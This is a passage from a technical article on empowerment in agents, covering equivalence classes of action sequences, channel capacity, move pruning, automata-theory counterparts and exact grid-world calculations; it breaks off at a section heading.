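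In the middle, borderline case, the third row's divergence equals $C$ but its weight is zero. Nakagawa and colleagues found that the algorithm is slow here, because the error in the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$ instead of exponentially. They show that in cases like this one, where no unused row has a divergence below $C$, the mutual information approaches capacity faster than the weights approach their limits.

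### How many sequences are enough

At least one optimal distribution over action sequences uses no more sequences than there are readings. The proof starts from any optimum and holds its average outcome distribution $r^*$ fixed. This also fixes the entropy of the reading, so the mutual information can rise only if the average noise, $\sum_a p(a)\,H(S|a)$, falls. The average noise is linear in the probabilities $p(a)$, which must satisfy one linear equation per reading, $\sum_a p(a)\,p(s|a) = r^*(s)$. Together these equations also make the probabilities sum to 1. A linear problem of this kind always has a best solution with at most as many non-zero variables as equations.

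*Precoding for the AWGN Channel with Discrete Interference* (2007) uses this linear-programming argument to bound the number of inputs needed in a radio problem. *On the Capacity-Achieving Input of the Gaussian Channel with Polar Quantization* (2022) uses a related geometric theorem to reach the bound for a receiver with finitely many possible outputs. The transmitter has a continuum of possible inputs but needs no more of them than the receiver has outputs.

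This can be a large reduction for an agent. On an open grid, five steps of moving in one of four directions or staying put can end in at most 61 cells. If each move sometimes fails, the 3,125 sequences may fall into many more than 61 classes, but 61 sequences are enough to reach capacity. The result does not identify these sequences, and other optimal distributions may use more. Fewer can also be enough, as in the ring of four lamps, where only two settings are needed.

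### Exact equality is fragile

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions at each of ten steps, and each of the 1,024 possible sequences leaves the lamp lit with probability exactly 0.5. The sequences form one class, and the agent has no empowerment. Then slight wear in the mechanism spreads the probabilities evenly between 0.499 and 0.501, so no two are the same. There are now 1,024 classes, and $\log_2 K$ has risen from 0 to 10 bits. But all the rows between the two extremes are mixtures of those two, so the capacity is only that of a button with an error rate of 49.9%, about 0.000003 bits.

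Estimating the table from experience has a similar effect. Suppose two equivalent sequences each have an even chance of lighting the lamp. If an agent tries each sequence 1,000 times, the lamp will light equally often for both only about one time in 56. With many sequences, nearly every class splits. Later simulations avoid this by grouping sequences whose outcomes are similar, even if not identical.

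Capacity can't jump in this way. Yang and colleagues quote a bound on how far the mutual information can move when the table changes. Let $\delta$ be the largest change in any row, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in its entries. With $m$ inputs and $n$ readings, the mutual information moves by at most

$$3\delta\log_2(mn-1) + 3h(\delta)$$

For each table, some optimal distribution over the sequences uses at most $n$ of them, where $n$ is the number of readings. The bound on the change in capacity can therefore use $n$ in place of $m$, the total number of sequences. With two readings and $\delta = 0.001$, the capacity can change by at most 0.04 bits, whether the agent has ten sequences or ten million. The change in the example was far smaller.

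The optimal weights are less stable than the capacity. *Algorithmic Computability and Approximability of Capacity-Achieving Input Distributions* (Boche, Schaefer and Poor, 2022) gives an example with three inputs and two readings. Input 1 always gives one reading, and inputs 2 and 3 always give the other. Any optimum gives input 1 half the probability and can split the other half between inputs 2 and 3 in any way. If input 3 has even a tiny probability of giving the wrong reading, the only optimum never uses input 3. If input 2 has the error instead, the only optimum never uses input 2. The capacity is 1 bit in all three cases.

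Boche and colleagues use this jump to prove that no algorithm can compute the optimal weights of an arbitrary channel, or even approximate them to within a total error of less than one half. So although the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm has a stopping rule for the capacity, it can never have a general one for the weights. This is because a program that receives the probabilities as ever better approximations can eventually confirm that two rows differ, but never that they are equal. The same limit applies to computing exact classes. In this example, at least, the combined weight of the two near-duplicates stays at one half, and only its division between them is unstable.

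In practice the algorithm rarely runs long enough to show the jump. If input 3 goes wrong one time in a thousand, its weight relative to input 2 takes about 88 updates to halve, but the mutual information is within about 0.01 bits of capacity almost from the start.

### The effective number of options

Jung and colleagues describe empowerment as the logarithm of the *effective* number of successor states that an agent can bring about, so that number is $2^{\mathfrak{E}}$ when empowerment is in bits. In their three-state example, the effective number for one step is 2 in the state where the two actions lead to different states, 1 in the trap, and 1.71 in the remaining state, where the actions' outcomes overlap.

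| Situation | Sequences | Classes | Effective options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working lamp, two steps | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Faulty button | 2 | 2 | 1.44 |
| Faulty button and random switch | 3 | 3 | 1.44 |
| Dial with eleven settings | 11 | 11 | 2 |
| Worn mechanism, ten steps | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1.000002 |

The effective number can't exceed the number of classes, $K$, or the number of readings, and in a deterministic world it equals $K$. With noise it is more stable than $K$, because it depends on how different the classes are. A change of 0.01 bits in empowerment alters it by 0.7%, while an arbitrarily small change in the table can multiply $K$ by a thousand.

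An agent with 1.44 effective options would have the same capacity per use as one with 1.44 perfectly reliable options, if a fractional number of options made sense. The comparison, like capacity itself, applies to repeated uses. With a hundred uses of the faulty button, an agent could send roughly $2^{53}$ different messages with few errors, using some of the $2^{100}$ possible patterns of pressing and waiting.

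The effective number of options doesn't measure how reliable they are. For example, a dial might have four settings, each of which produces its own reading 81% of the time and one of the other three at random otherwise. Its capacity is almost exactly 1 bit, so it has about 2 effective options, the same as the working lamp, even though the lamp offers only two readings and always produces the one the agent chooses.

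## When it is safe to plan with one sequence per class

An agent with a goal could save work by evaluating only one action sequence from each equivalence class. Whether this is safe depends on what the agent values and whether it will keep acting after the reading at the horizon.

### Goals that depend only on the final reading

Suppose the agent assigns a value $u(s)$ to each sensor reading and cares about nothing else. The expected value of sequence $a$ is then

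$$V(a) = \sum_s p(s|a)\,u(s)$$

The sequence enters this formula only through its row, $p(s|a)$. Sequences in the same class share a row, so they have the same expected value, and the agent needs to evaluate only one of them. This holds for any values $u(s)$, so the agent can work out the classes before it knows its goal. One member is also enough if the agent judges a sequence by its worst possible reading, or by its chance of reaching some minimum value, because those also depend on the sequence only through its row.

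Small differences between rows matter little here. If two rows differ by $\delta$ (half the total absolute difference between their entries), their expected values differ by at most $\delta$ times the difference in value between the best and worst readings.

No coarser grouping has this property for every goal. If two sequences have different rows, some reading is more likely after one than after the other, so they have different values for an agent that wants only that reading.

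An agent that only wants the highest expected value can still drop any class whose row is a mixture of other rows. The mixture's expected value is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of those rows is as good. One sequence per extreme row is therefore enough. On the dial with eleven settings, the agent needs the top setting if it wants the lamp lit and the bottom one if it wants the lamp dark, and never needs the nine in between. It can't safely drop any extreme row before it knows its goal, because each is the only best choice for some goal.

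Classes can also split as the agent learns more. An agent that doesn't know which of the two light buttons turns the light on can ignore one of them for the current decision. But if it discarded that button permanently, it would have no control over the light after learning which button turns it on.

### Sequences that capacity leaves out

It is tempting to go further and keep only the sequences that have positive weight when the channel reaches capacity. This isn't safe, because an unused sequence can still be the best way to get a particular reading. A channel with three readings shows how much the agent could lose:

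| Sequence | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Divergence from the average, in bits | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.667 | 1/2 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.667 | 1/2 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.467 | 0 |

The average outcome distribution is (0.475, 0.475, 0.05) and the capacity is 0.667 bits. C's divergence from this average is below the capacity, so by the optimality condition C gets no weight. But for an agent that wants the third reading, deleting C would cut the chance of success from 30% to 5%, which is the chance with either A or B.

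Capacity favours sequences that the agent could identify from the reading, but 70% of the time C produces a reading that A or B produces more often. C would get weight only if its chance of producing the third reading rose above about 36%, with the remainder split evenly between the other two readings.

The loss can be far greater than a factor of six. If the rows are changed to (0.9999, 0, 0.0001), (0, 0.9999, 0.0001) and (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), the capacity is almost exactly 1 bit and the third sequence's divergence is 0.86 bits. The third sequence therefore still gets no weight, although it is a thousand times as likely as either of the others to produce the third reading.

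An agent that keeps only the weighted sequences keeps at least one that can produce each reachable reading. If an unused sequence could produce a reading that no weighted sequence could, its divergence would be infinite, which the optimality condition rules out. In a deterministic world this makes the method safe, because a sequence that can produce a reading always produces it. In a noisy world, the only remaining sequence that can produce a reading may almost never do so.

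### Costs, dangers and hidden switches

Merging whole classes can also fail, because $V(a)$ leaves out everything that happens before the final reading. Two routes might take a robot to the same charging station, one over carpet and the other over broken glass. If the sensor registers only the robot's position and both routes always reach the station, they are equivalent, and the robot might keep the route over the glass.

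When a cost is simply subtracted from the value of the reading, the agent can keep only the member of each class with the lowest expected cost, because all the members do equally well on the reading. This choice depends on how the agent weighs its costs, so it would have to choose again if it started to care more about noise than about energy. Fatal dangers may need no separate cost. Klyubin and colleagues suggest accounting for a predator by assuming that all actions have the same effect once the agent is dead.

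A hidden change in the world causes more trouble, because it can affect what the agent can do next. Suppose an agent on a grid senses only its position. The cell to its east contains a floor switch that opens a door. The door is on the north side of the cell to the agent's north-east, and it starts closed. "East, north" and "north, east" both take the agent to the cell with the door, so they are equivalent over two steps. But only "east, north" crosses the switch. If the agent keeps "north, east" as the representative, it will conclude that it can't get through the door when it looks for a third action.

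The mistake is to merge sequences over two steps and then extend only the representative. The definition itself puts "east, north, north" and "north, east, north" in different classes over three steps, because they end in different cells. The same mistake would occur if the agent merged "wait" with "unplug" because both leave the lamp dark.

Some hidden differences never affect what the agent senses later. In the 2005 world with a box that the agent can push, the box doesn't obstruct the agent. If the agent senses only its own position, two sequences that leave the box in different places will give the same readings whatever it does next. The agent can safely merge these sequences if its goals concern only its own position, but not if it has to deliver the box.

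### Which classes survive longer plans

Equal distributions over the full state of the world are enough to make merging safe when the agent adds later actions. Let $r$ be the full state after sequence $a$ or $b$, and let $w$ be any further sequence of actions. If $p(r|a) = p(r|b)$ for every $r$, then

$$p(s|aw) = \sum_r p(r|a)\,p(s|r,w) = \sum_r p(r|b)\,p(s|r,w) = p(s|bw)$$

The term $p(s|r,w)$ is the same on both sides because the full state includes everything about the past that can affect the future. The agent can therefore merge $a$ and $b$ straight away and extend only one of them. This assumes that later actions don't depend on what the agent sensed during $a$ or $b$. If they do, the agent may prefer the sequence that gave it more information.

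Two equivalent sequences may stop being equivalent when the same actions are added before both. For an agent just south of a wall, "north" and "stay" lead to the same full state, but "south, north" and "south, stay" don't. To treat the longer sequences as equivalent, the agent needs to know that the original two are equivalent from every state the added actions might lead to.

Johnstone, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *More Efficient Exploration with Symbolic Priors on Action Sequence Equivalences*, use a condition strong enough for both purposes. They work with deterministic worlds and distinguish sequences that lead to the same state from one particular starting state from sequences that do so from every starting state. Equivalences from every state can be joined end to end. If $w_1 \sim w_2$ and $w_3 \sim w_4$, then

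$$w_1 w_3 \sim w_2 w_4$$

The proof is that $w_1$ and $w_2$ lead from any state to the same next state, and from there $w_3$ and $w_4$ lead to the same final state. For noisy worlds, the paper proposes replacing equal states with equal distributions over states, and the proof still works.

A designer can describe many equivalences with a short list, because an agent can derive others by repeatedly replacing parts of a sequence with equivalent ones. If opening a door twice has the same effect as opening it once, then so does opening it three or more times. If "left, right" is equivalent to "right, left", then "left, left, right, right" is equivalent to "right, right, left, left". Johnstone and colleagues prove that any equivalence an agent derives this way is correct if the original list is correct.

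That proviso is easy to break. At the left edge of a screen, "left, right" leaves a player one step in from the edge, while "right, left" leaves the player at the edge. Johnstone and colleagues treated the two as equivalent in the Atari game *Carnival* anyway, and they list the resulting bias as one possible reason their method helped only marginally there. They expect the method to tolerate small errors in general. That seems reasonable for exploration, where the agent only needs to try a good variety of things, but a planner can't reach a goal if a small error makes it drop the only route there.

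The possible combinations are as follows, where "no" means "not in general":

| What the two sequences have in common | Safe to add the same later actions? | Safe to add the same earlier actions? |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution over readings, from one start | No | No |
| Distribution over full states, from one start | Yes | No |
| Distribution over readings, from every state | No | Yes |
| Distribution over full states, from every state | Yes | Yes |

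Empowerment's equivalence classes, shown in the top row, are safe for choosing among complete sequences of the given length, but knowing them isn't enough to build longer plans.

### Counterparts in automata theory

As the box example shows, the agent can treat two sequences as equivalent even if they end in different full states, as long as no later actions would lead to different readings. Automata theory has used this condition since the 1950s. A finite automaton reads a string of symbols one at a time and then accepts or rejects it. In the Myhill-Nerode theorem, two strings are equivalent if, whatever string follows them, the automaton accepts both or neither. The resulting classes correspond exactly to the states of the smallest automaton that accepts the same strings.

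If the symbols are actions and the verdict is the sensor reading, equivalent strings are action sequences that an agent in a deterministic world can merge however long it keeps acting. *L\* Search and Inference of Deterministic Finite Automata* (2016) describes a way to build the smallest automaton that gives these verdicts by experiment. The algorithm keeps a list of strings shown to be inequivalent, along with the tests that distinguish them. A single test can prove that two strings are inequivalent, but no finite number of tests can prove that they are equivalent without further knowledge of the automaton.

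In *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata* (1994), Rivest and Schapire define a test as a sequence of actions followed by a yes-or-no observation. Two tests are equivalent if they give the same result from every state, and the *diversity* of an environment is its number of classes of equivalent tests. In one of their examples, a robot sees only the leftmost bit in a ring of bits and can flip that bit or rotate the whole ring left or right. A ring of ten bits has 1,024 possible states, but its diversity is only 20, because each bit has one class of tests for its value and one for the opposite value.

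Diversity isn't always this small. For an environment with $n$ states, it can be as low as $\log_2 n$ or as high as $2^n$. Low diversity can make even a huge environment manageable. Rivest and Schapire's program worked out the structure of an environment based on Rubik's Cube, with about $10^{19}$ states, in about two minutes on a computer of the time.

The ring of bits also illustrates the third row of the table above. Write L and R for the rotations and F for the flip. The sequences LFRR and R always give the same reading, as Rivest and Schapire point out, even though LFRR flips a bit that the robot can't see at the end. Putting the same actions in front of both changes nothing, because the readings agree from every state. But if the robot adds LL at the end, the flipped bit comes into view and the two readings are always opposite. (In a ring of three bits, RRRR does the same as R, so the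 example doesn't depend on the sequences having different lengths.)

Two sequences in the same Myhill-Nerode class stay equivalent when the same actions are added after both, while Rivest and Schapire's classes have this property for actions added before. In an environment with one yes-or-no observation, reversing the strings turns one kind of class into the other, so the environment's diversity equals the number of states in the smallest automaton that accepts the same strings written backwards.

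### Noise and predictive states

Littman, Sutton and Singh (2002), in *Predictive Representations of State*, extended this approach to noisy worlds. Their tests specify a reading after every action, and the prediction for each test is the probability of getting those readings if the agent takes those actions. They represent the state of the world by the predictions for a small set of core tests, whose predictions are enough to compute the prediction for any other test. The number of core tests never needs to exceed the number of hidden states.

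One of their examples shows how long a difference between two sequences can go undetected. The world has five hidden states in a row. "Float" moves the system one place left or right at random, or leaves it in place if the move would take it past an end. "Reset" sends it to the rightmost state. The reading is 1 if "reset" is used when the system is already in the rightmost state, and 0 otherwise.

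Suppose the system starts there, and compare "reset, float" with "float, float":

| Actions added | Chance of reading 1 after "reset, float" | Chance of reading 1 after "float, float" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| reset | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| float, reset | 0.5 | 0.375 |

The two sequences are equivalent after two steps, and they remain equivalent if the agent adds any single action. They differ only when the agent adds "float, reset". An agent that looked one step further before merging would still have merged them by mistake.

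Two action sequences need to be compared only on the core tests. The procedure of Littman and colleagues finds five core tests for this world, the longest of which has four actions. If two sequences lead to the same predictions for all five, they lead to the same predictions for every test, because the prediction for any other test is a weighted sum of those five predictions.

Rudary and Singh use a test closer to empowerment in *A Nonlinear Predictive State Representation*. Their "e-test" is a sequence of actions followed by a single reading at the end, so its prediction is one entry in an outcome distribution. They show that a core set of these tests predicts all the others, again as weighted sums. So two action sequences that give the same predictions for the core set are safe to merge for any later plan that the agent fixes in advance and judges by its final reading. A ring of $k$ bits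 has $2^k$ states and a diversity of $2k$, but needs only $k + 1$ core e-tests. However, their algorithm for finding the core set needs a complete model of the hidden states.

### Choosing representatives consistently

Even if every equivalence is correct, an agent can lose all its good plans by being inconsistent about which sequences it drops. Suppose $abd$ and $acd$ are the only shortest plans to a goal, $ab$ has the same effect as $ac$, and $bd$ has the same effect as $cd$. If the agent drops $ab$ in favour of $ac$, it loses $abd$. If it also drops $cd$ in favour of $bd$, it loses $acd$ too.

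Burch and Holte (2012), in *Automatic Move Pruning Revisited*, found this problem in their own software. The program dropped a sequence of moves whenever another sequence cost no more, was possible wherever the dropped one was, and led to the same state from there. Each decision was correct by itself, but in a 3 × 3 sliding-tile puzzle with three blanks, the program ruled out all eight of the shortest sequences from one arrangement to another, each four moves long.

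Their solution is to put all sequences in a single order, such as shorter ones first and then alphabetically, and to drop a sequence only in favour of an earlier one. Adding the same actions before and after two sequences must not change which of them comes first. This works because the earliest of the optimal plans between two states can't contain a dropped sequence. If it did, replacing that sequence with its earlier substitute would give a plan that was just as good but came earlier in the order, which is a contradiction. So at least one optimal plan always remains. In the example above, alphabetical order drops $ac$ and $cd$, and leaves $abd$.

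Some search programs remember the states they have visited and ignore any new path to one of them that is no better than the path already found. *Automatic move pruning for single-agent search* (Holte and Burch, 2014) warns that combining this method with move pruning is not safe in general, although each is safe alone.

### How much work the agent saves

On an open grid, an agent that can move in four directions or stay put can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells in $n$ steps. If nothing else in the world changes, the agent's position is the full state, so after every step it can keep one sequence for each cell and drop the rest. To plan five steps ahead, it extends sequences from 1, 5, 13, 25 and then 41 cells, or 85 in total. Trying five actions from each takes 425 calls to a model of the world. Keeping every sequence would take 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 calls.

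| Steps | Model calls for the whole tree | Model calls with one sequence per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 155 | 95 |
| 5 | 3,905 | 425 |
| 10 | 12,207,030 | 3,350 |

The whole tree grows exponentially with the number of steps, while the merged version grows roughly with the cube of that number. An agent that also stores its results from earlier steps needs even fewer calls. It tries the five actions only once from each of the 41 cells within four steps of the start, which takes 205 calls.

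The agent saves these calls only if it merges equivalent sequences as it builds them. If it first computes the outcomes of all 3,125 five-step sequences and then sorts them into 61 classes, it saves none. Sorting can still help if the agent expects to have many different goals from the same starting point, since it then compares 61 expected values for each new goal instead of 3,125.

When the world has hidden parts, the agent has to compare full states, or the predictions for a set of core tests, at every step but the last. At the last step it can compare just the readings, because no actions follow. Noise makes exact matches rare, but the agent can also merge sequences that nearly match. If two distributions over full states differ by $\delta$, taking the same later actions from both can't increase the difference. An agent that merges after each of $n$ steps, always keeping a representative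 within $\delta$ of the sequences it drops, therefore loses at most $n\delta$ times the gap in value between the best reading and the worst. With five steps and $\delta = 0.01$, the loss is at most 5% of that gap.

Planning with one sequence per class assumes that the agent already has a model or that someone has given it a list of equivalences. In 2008 Klyubin and colleagues acknowledged that most of their experiments needed a "detachable" model of the world, which let them return the agent to the same situation and try something else. An agent that is still learning how its world works also has to discover the classes.

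## Exact calculations in grid worlds

In a small world with simple rules, the rules determine every row of the channel exactly, so the channel doesn't have to be estimated. One can list the equivalence classes and see why two sequences belong to the same class or to different ones. Klyubin and colleagues published exact results of this kind in 2005 for an open grid, a maze and a grid with a box in it.

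### The open grid

The agent lives on an infinite square grid. At each step it can move to one of the four adjacent cells or do nothing, and its sensor reports its position. Nothing is random, so two sequences are equivalent exactly when they end in the same cell, and empowerment is $\log_2 K$.

Over two steps, the 25 sequences fall into 13 classes. Five sequences return the agent to its starting cell (doing nothing twice, or stepping out and back in one of four directions). Two sequences lead to each of the four adjacent cells, because the agent can wait before or after the move. Two also lead to each of the four diagonal cells, such as "north, east" and "east, north". Only one sequence leads to each of the four cells two steps away in a straight line.

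In general, $4d$ cells lie exactly $d$ steps away, so the number of classes is

$$1 + 4(1 + 2 + \dots + n) = 2n^2 + 2n + 1$$

| Steps | Sequences | Classes | Average class size | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2.32 |
| 2 | 25 | 13 | 1.9 | 3.70 |
| 3 | 125 | 25 | 5 | 4.64 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 61 | 51 | 5.93 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 221 | 44,188 | 7.79 |

Without the "do nothing" action, there would be 36 classes after five steps instead of 61, and empowerment would be 5.17 bits. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, each move changes the colour of the agent's square, so after five moves the agent can only be on squares of one colour.

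### Walls

The maze is a 10 × 10 grid with walls between some cells. An agent that walks into a wall stays where it is. In a dead end, three of the four moves are therefore equivalent to doing nothing, so the one-step action sequences form two classes.

| Steps | Lowest empowerment in the maze | Highest empowerment in the maze | Open grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit (2 classes) | 2.32 bits (5 classes) | 2.32 bits |
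| 2 | 1.58 bits (3 classes) | 3.70 bits (13 classes) | 3.70 bits |
| 5 | 3.46 bits (11 classes) | 5.52 bits (46 classes) | 5.93 bits |
| 10 | 4.50 bits (22 or 23 classes) | 6.41 bits (85 classes) | 7.79 bits |

The class counts follow from the published ranges, except for the lowest ten-step value. That value can't be quite right as printed, because 22 classes would give 4.46 bits and 23 would give 4.52.

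One-step empowerment only reflects walls that touch the agent's own cell. As Salge and colleagues point out, an agent in a small room can therefore have the same one-step empowerment as one in an open field. In the middle of a 3 × 3 room, for example, the agent has five classes over one step, the same number as in an open field. Over two steps it has nine, compared with 13 in an open field.

### A box that the agent may or may not sense

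For the box world, Klyubin and colleagues calculated five-step empowerment under four conditions. The box was either fixed or pushable, and the sensor reported either the agent's position alone or the positions of both the agent and the box.

| | Sensor reports only the agent's position | Sensor also reports the box's position |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Pushable box | 5.93 bits everywhere | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

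A fixed box blocks movement like a wall, so an agent standing next to it can reach only 58 of the usual 61 cells. The agent can't enter the box's own cell, and it can't reach the two farthest cells directly behind the box because walking around takes two extra steps. Sensing the box makes no difference, since its position never changes.

A pushable box doesn't block the agent, so if the sensor doesn't detect the box, the agent has 61 classes wherever it starts. If the sensor does detect it, the box's final position can split those classes.

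The maximum of 7.79 bits corresponds to 221 classes. The agent gets this many when it starts in the same cell as the box, which it can leave without moving the box. To push the box east, it steps out to the west and then back in. Counting by where the box ends up gives:

| Final position of the box | Classes |
|---|---|
| Where it started | 61 |
| One cell north, south, east or west | 4 × 22 = 88 |
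| Two cells away in a straight line | 4 × 11 = 44 |
| Three cells away in a straight line | 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Four cells away in a straight line | 4 × 1 = 4 |
| One cell away diagonally | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Total | 221 |

The 22 in the second row is the number of cells the agent can reach after the first push without pushing again. The first push takes two steps. In the remaining three, the agent could normally reach 25 cells, but it can't reach the box's new cell or the two behind it.

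The same 3,125 sequences have the same effects on the world as before, but the better sensor splits their 61 classes into 221. By coincidence, an agent on an empty grid would need ten steps to have 221 classes.

Csaky proves a general limit on how much control a sensor can fail to register. The capacity of the channel to the full state exceeds the capacity of the channel to the sensor reading by at most the largest uncertainty about the state that can remain once the reading is known. In the box world, one final position of the agent is compatible with up to 11 positions of the box, so the limit is $\log_2 11$, or 3.46 bits. The actual difference is only 1.86 bits because most of the agent's final positions are compatible with far fewer positions of the box.

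Which sensor is better depends on what the designer wants. An agent that seeks empowerment will approach the box if it can sense the box's position and starts close enough. More than five cells away, empowerment is 5.93 bits in every direction, so the agent can't use it to locate the box. Salge and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants the agent to concentrate on its own location could calculate empowerment with a location sensor alone.

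### The "Tragedy of the Greek Gods"

More detailed sensors split classes and longer horizons add new ones, but increasing either without limit fails because an agent that senses everything or can reach everything finds every place equally good. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after the gods of the Trojan War, who had to work through human fighters with limited knowledge and power.

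One extreme is a sensor that records every action the agent has taken. Each sequence then produces its own reading, so no two sequences are equivalent. With five actions, empowerment over $n$ steps is $n\log_2 5$ bits everywhere, including dead ends and open fields. Over five steps, that is 11.61 bits.

Recording every position is slightly less extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define the output as the agent's whole trajectory of states, so in a deterministic world their version of empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories. On the open grid this gives the same value as recording the actions, because each action leads to a different cell. In the maze, walking into a wall and doing nothing still give the same trajectory, so a dead end has lower empowerment than a junction.

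At the other extreme, the horizon is long enough for the agent to reach every state. The maze has 100 cells, and the agent can get from any cell to any other in at most 99 steps. With a horizon that long, its action sequences fall into 100 classes and its empowerment is 6.64 bits wherever it starts. With only ten steps, an agent in the best starting cell can reach 85 cells.

When the sensor records everything, no two action sequences are equivalent, so merging sequences can't simplify planning. When the horizon is very long, empowerment is no longer useful for comparing places, but the equivalence classes are more useful for planning than at shorter horizons. Nearly all the sequences are redundant, and the agent needs to keep only one for each of the 100 cells it might want to reach.

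A sensor with few readings can also produce a flat landscape. The companion paper by Klyubin and colleagues describes a grid with a signal source at its centre. The sensor samples the signal in several nearby cells and reports which sample is strongest. They fixed a sensor with 16 possible readings, which limits empowerment to 4 bits, and used an evolutionary search to find the best set of up to ten actions. They calculated the four-step channel exactly for each candidate set.

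Near the source, four available actions were enough to reach the full 4 bits of empowerment. They give 256 sequences over four steps, far more than the 16 readings can distinguish. At distances of 20 cells or more, the agent couldn't travel far enough to change the reading much, and empowerment was 2.81 bits. When the experimenters allowed longer jumps, empowerment reached 4 bits at all six starting places they tested, because the agent could now produce every reading from each of them.

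The reverse experiment kept the actions fixed and used the search to design a sensor with up to 20 distinct readings. At the source, the best sensor gave an empowerment of $\log_2 20$, or 4.32 bits, although the agent could reach 41 cells in four steps. At the most distant place tested, the highest empowerment was again 2.81 bits.

Salge and colleagues described the right level of sensing and power as an open research question in 2013. The calculations suggest checking empowerment against its two ceilings, the logarithm of the number of sequences and the logarithm of the number of readings. If it reaches either ceiling everywhere, it can't distinguish one place from another.

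### A ring world with a lens and a budget

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* makes the choice of sensor an explicit part of the calculation. Its agent moves left or right around a ring. The full state also includes a damage flag, a two-phase clock and a budget that the agent spends on actions, including repairs. An output "lens" converts the full state into the sensor reading used in the calculation. In most of the calculations, the lens keeps only the agent's position.

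The budget also restricts the channel's inputs, since an action sequence is available only if its total cost fits within the agent's starting budget. This rule is easy to calculate but approximate, because the agent may gain budget on the way or run out at a particular step.

A budget deletes rows from the table without changing the rows that remain. It can remove some or all members of a class. A budget can never raise empowerment, and it leaves empowerment unchanged if every class that the optimum uses keeps at least one member. Otherwise, empowerment may fall.

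One of the paper's comparisons appears to contradict this. Median two-step empowerment is 1.66 bits with costs and 0.79 bits with the switch labelled "constraints off". Adding sequences can't reduce capacity, so the switch must also change something else, perhaps the dynamics or the set of states included in the median.

The clearest result concerns the order of actions. In one version of the ring world, the distance that "left" or "right" moves the agent depends on the phase of the clock. In the other version it doesn't. The median empowerment, in bits, is:

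| Steps | Moves depend on the clock | Moves don't depend on the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 1.66 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1.63 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.66 | 1.07 |

The versions with and without the clock match over one step but differ over two, the shortest length at which order can matter. The paper compares "right, left" with "left, right" from a single starting state. Their outcome distributions differ by 0.672 with the clock and by 0.096 without it, measured as half the total absolute difference between the entries. The difference without the clock, nearly 10 percentage points, is much too large to fall within numerical tolerance, although the paper treats those two distributions as the same on that basis. By the exact definition, the two sequences are still in separate classes, though close to merging.

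The table also shows empowerment falling at some longer horizons. That can't happen on the open grid, where the agent can always do nothing for the extra step. In the ring world, the fall could come from errors accumulating with each move or from a fixed budget ruling out more of the long sequences.

Another calculation sets all costs to zero and varies only how often moves go wrong. Across three levels of increasing reliability, median two-step empowerment rises from 0.73 to 1.00 to 1.34 bits. The agent has the same action sequences at each level, so the whole increase comes from their outcome distributions becoming more distinct.

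An exact calculation can still give the wrong empowerment if the channel is badly specified. In one of the paper's test cases, an outside schedule determines the next state and the agent's actions have no effect. All the rows of the channel matrix are identical, so there is one equivalence class and empowerment is 0 bits. If the modeller mistakenly treats the schedule as the agent's action, the same calculation gives 1 bit.

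### Calculating from beliefs

The ring-world calculations start from a fully specified state, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, calculate empowerment for an agent that doesn't know part of the state. The agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners. It knows its own position and energy, but it can tell whether a source has food only by standing on it. Elsewhere it relies on a belief, the probability it assigns to each source having food.

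The belief serves as the context, so each outcome distribution averages over the possible states of the food sources. The final reading consists of the agent's position, its energy and a signal about the food. Energy can therefore split classes, much as the box did. Two sequences that end in the same cell may leave the agent with different amounts of energy if only one passes through a food source.

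Lack of energy merges classes. Every step uses one unit of energy, and an agent with none can't move. An agent in the middle of the grid with three units left can't reach the food, which is four steps away. So only the first three actions of a five-step sequence have any effect, and the 3,125 sequences fall into 21 classes, one for each cell within three steps. With two units there are 13 classes, with one unit there are five, and with none there is a single class and no empowerment.

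An agent that seeks empowerment should therefore avoid starvation, even though it hasn't been told that food is good. In the simulations it went to one food source and stayed nearby, exploring only a little. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote attribute this to the five-step horizon. The two sources are eight steps apart, so an agent at one can't take the other into account.

A horizon of ten steps would cover both sources, but Mylonas and Moreno-Bote judged that it would take too much computation. They round each belief to the nearest 0.1, which gives 121 combinations for the two sources. With 25 cells and 31 energy levels, there are 93,775 starting points, each with its own table. Five-step sequences require about 293 million outcome distributions, and ten-step sequences would require more than 900 billion.

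Empowerment in the maze could be calculated exactly at ten steps because counting reachable cells is enough in a deterministic world. When outcomes are uncertain, full enumeration needs a row of outcome probabilities for every action sequence. Exact calculation can show how a wall, a sensor or an empty stomach creates equivalence classes of action sequences in a small world, but not how agents behave in worlds too large to enumerate. Even on this 25-cell grid, it doesn't settle whether an agent with a ten-step horizon would travel between the two food sources or stay at one.

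## Simulations that group sequences with similar outcomes

When an agent has too many action sequences to examine, merging exact equivalents may not shorten the list enough, and a little noise can split nearly every class. *Impoverished Empowerment* (Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv, presented in 2009) therefore limits how many sequences an agent may keep. If the limit is lower than the number of classes, sequences with different outcomes have to share a group, and the agent keeps one sequence from each group. The paper calls these groups "essentially meta actions", although the 2005 papers had used that term only for sequences with the same outcome distribution.

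The method has three stages:

1. Compute the outcome distribution of every sequence over a short horizon, usually fewer than six steps, and find the $p(a)$ that achieves capacity.
2. Assign the sequences to a fixed number of groups according to their outcomes.
3. Keep one sequence from each group and forget the rest.

The agent can consider everything briefly in a "working" memory, but it has only a small "long term" memory. A limit of four sequences caps the agent's empowerment at 2 bits.

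### The information bottleneck

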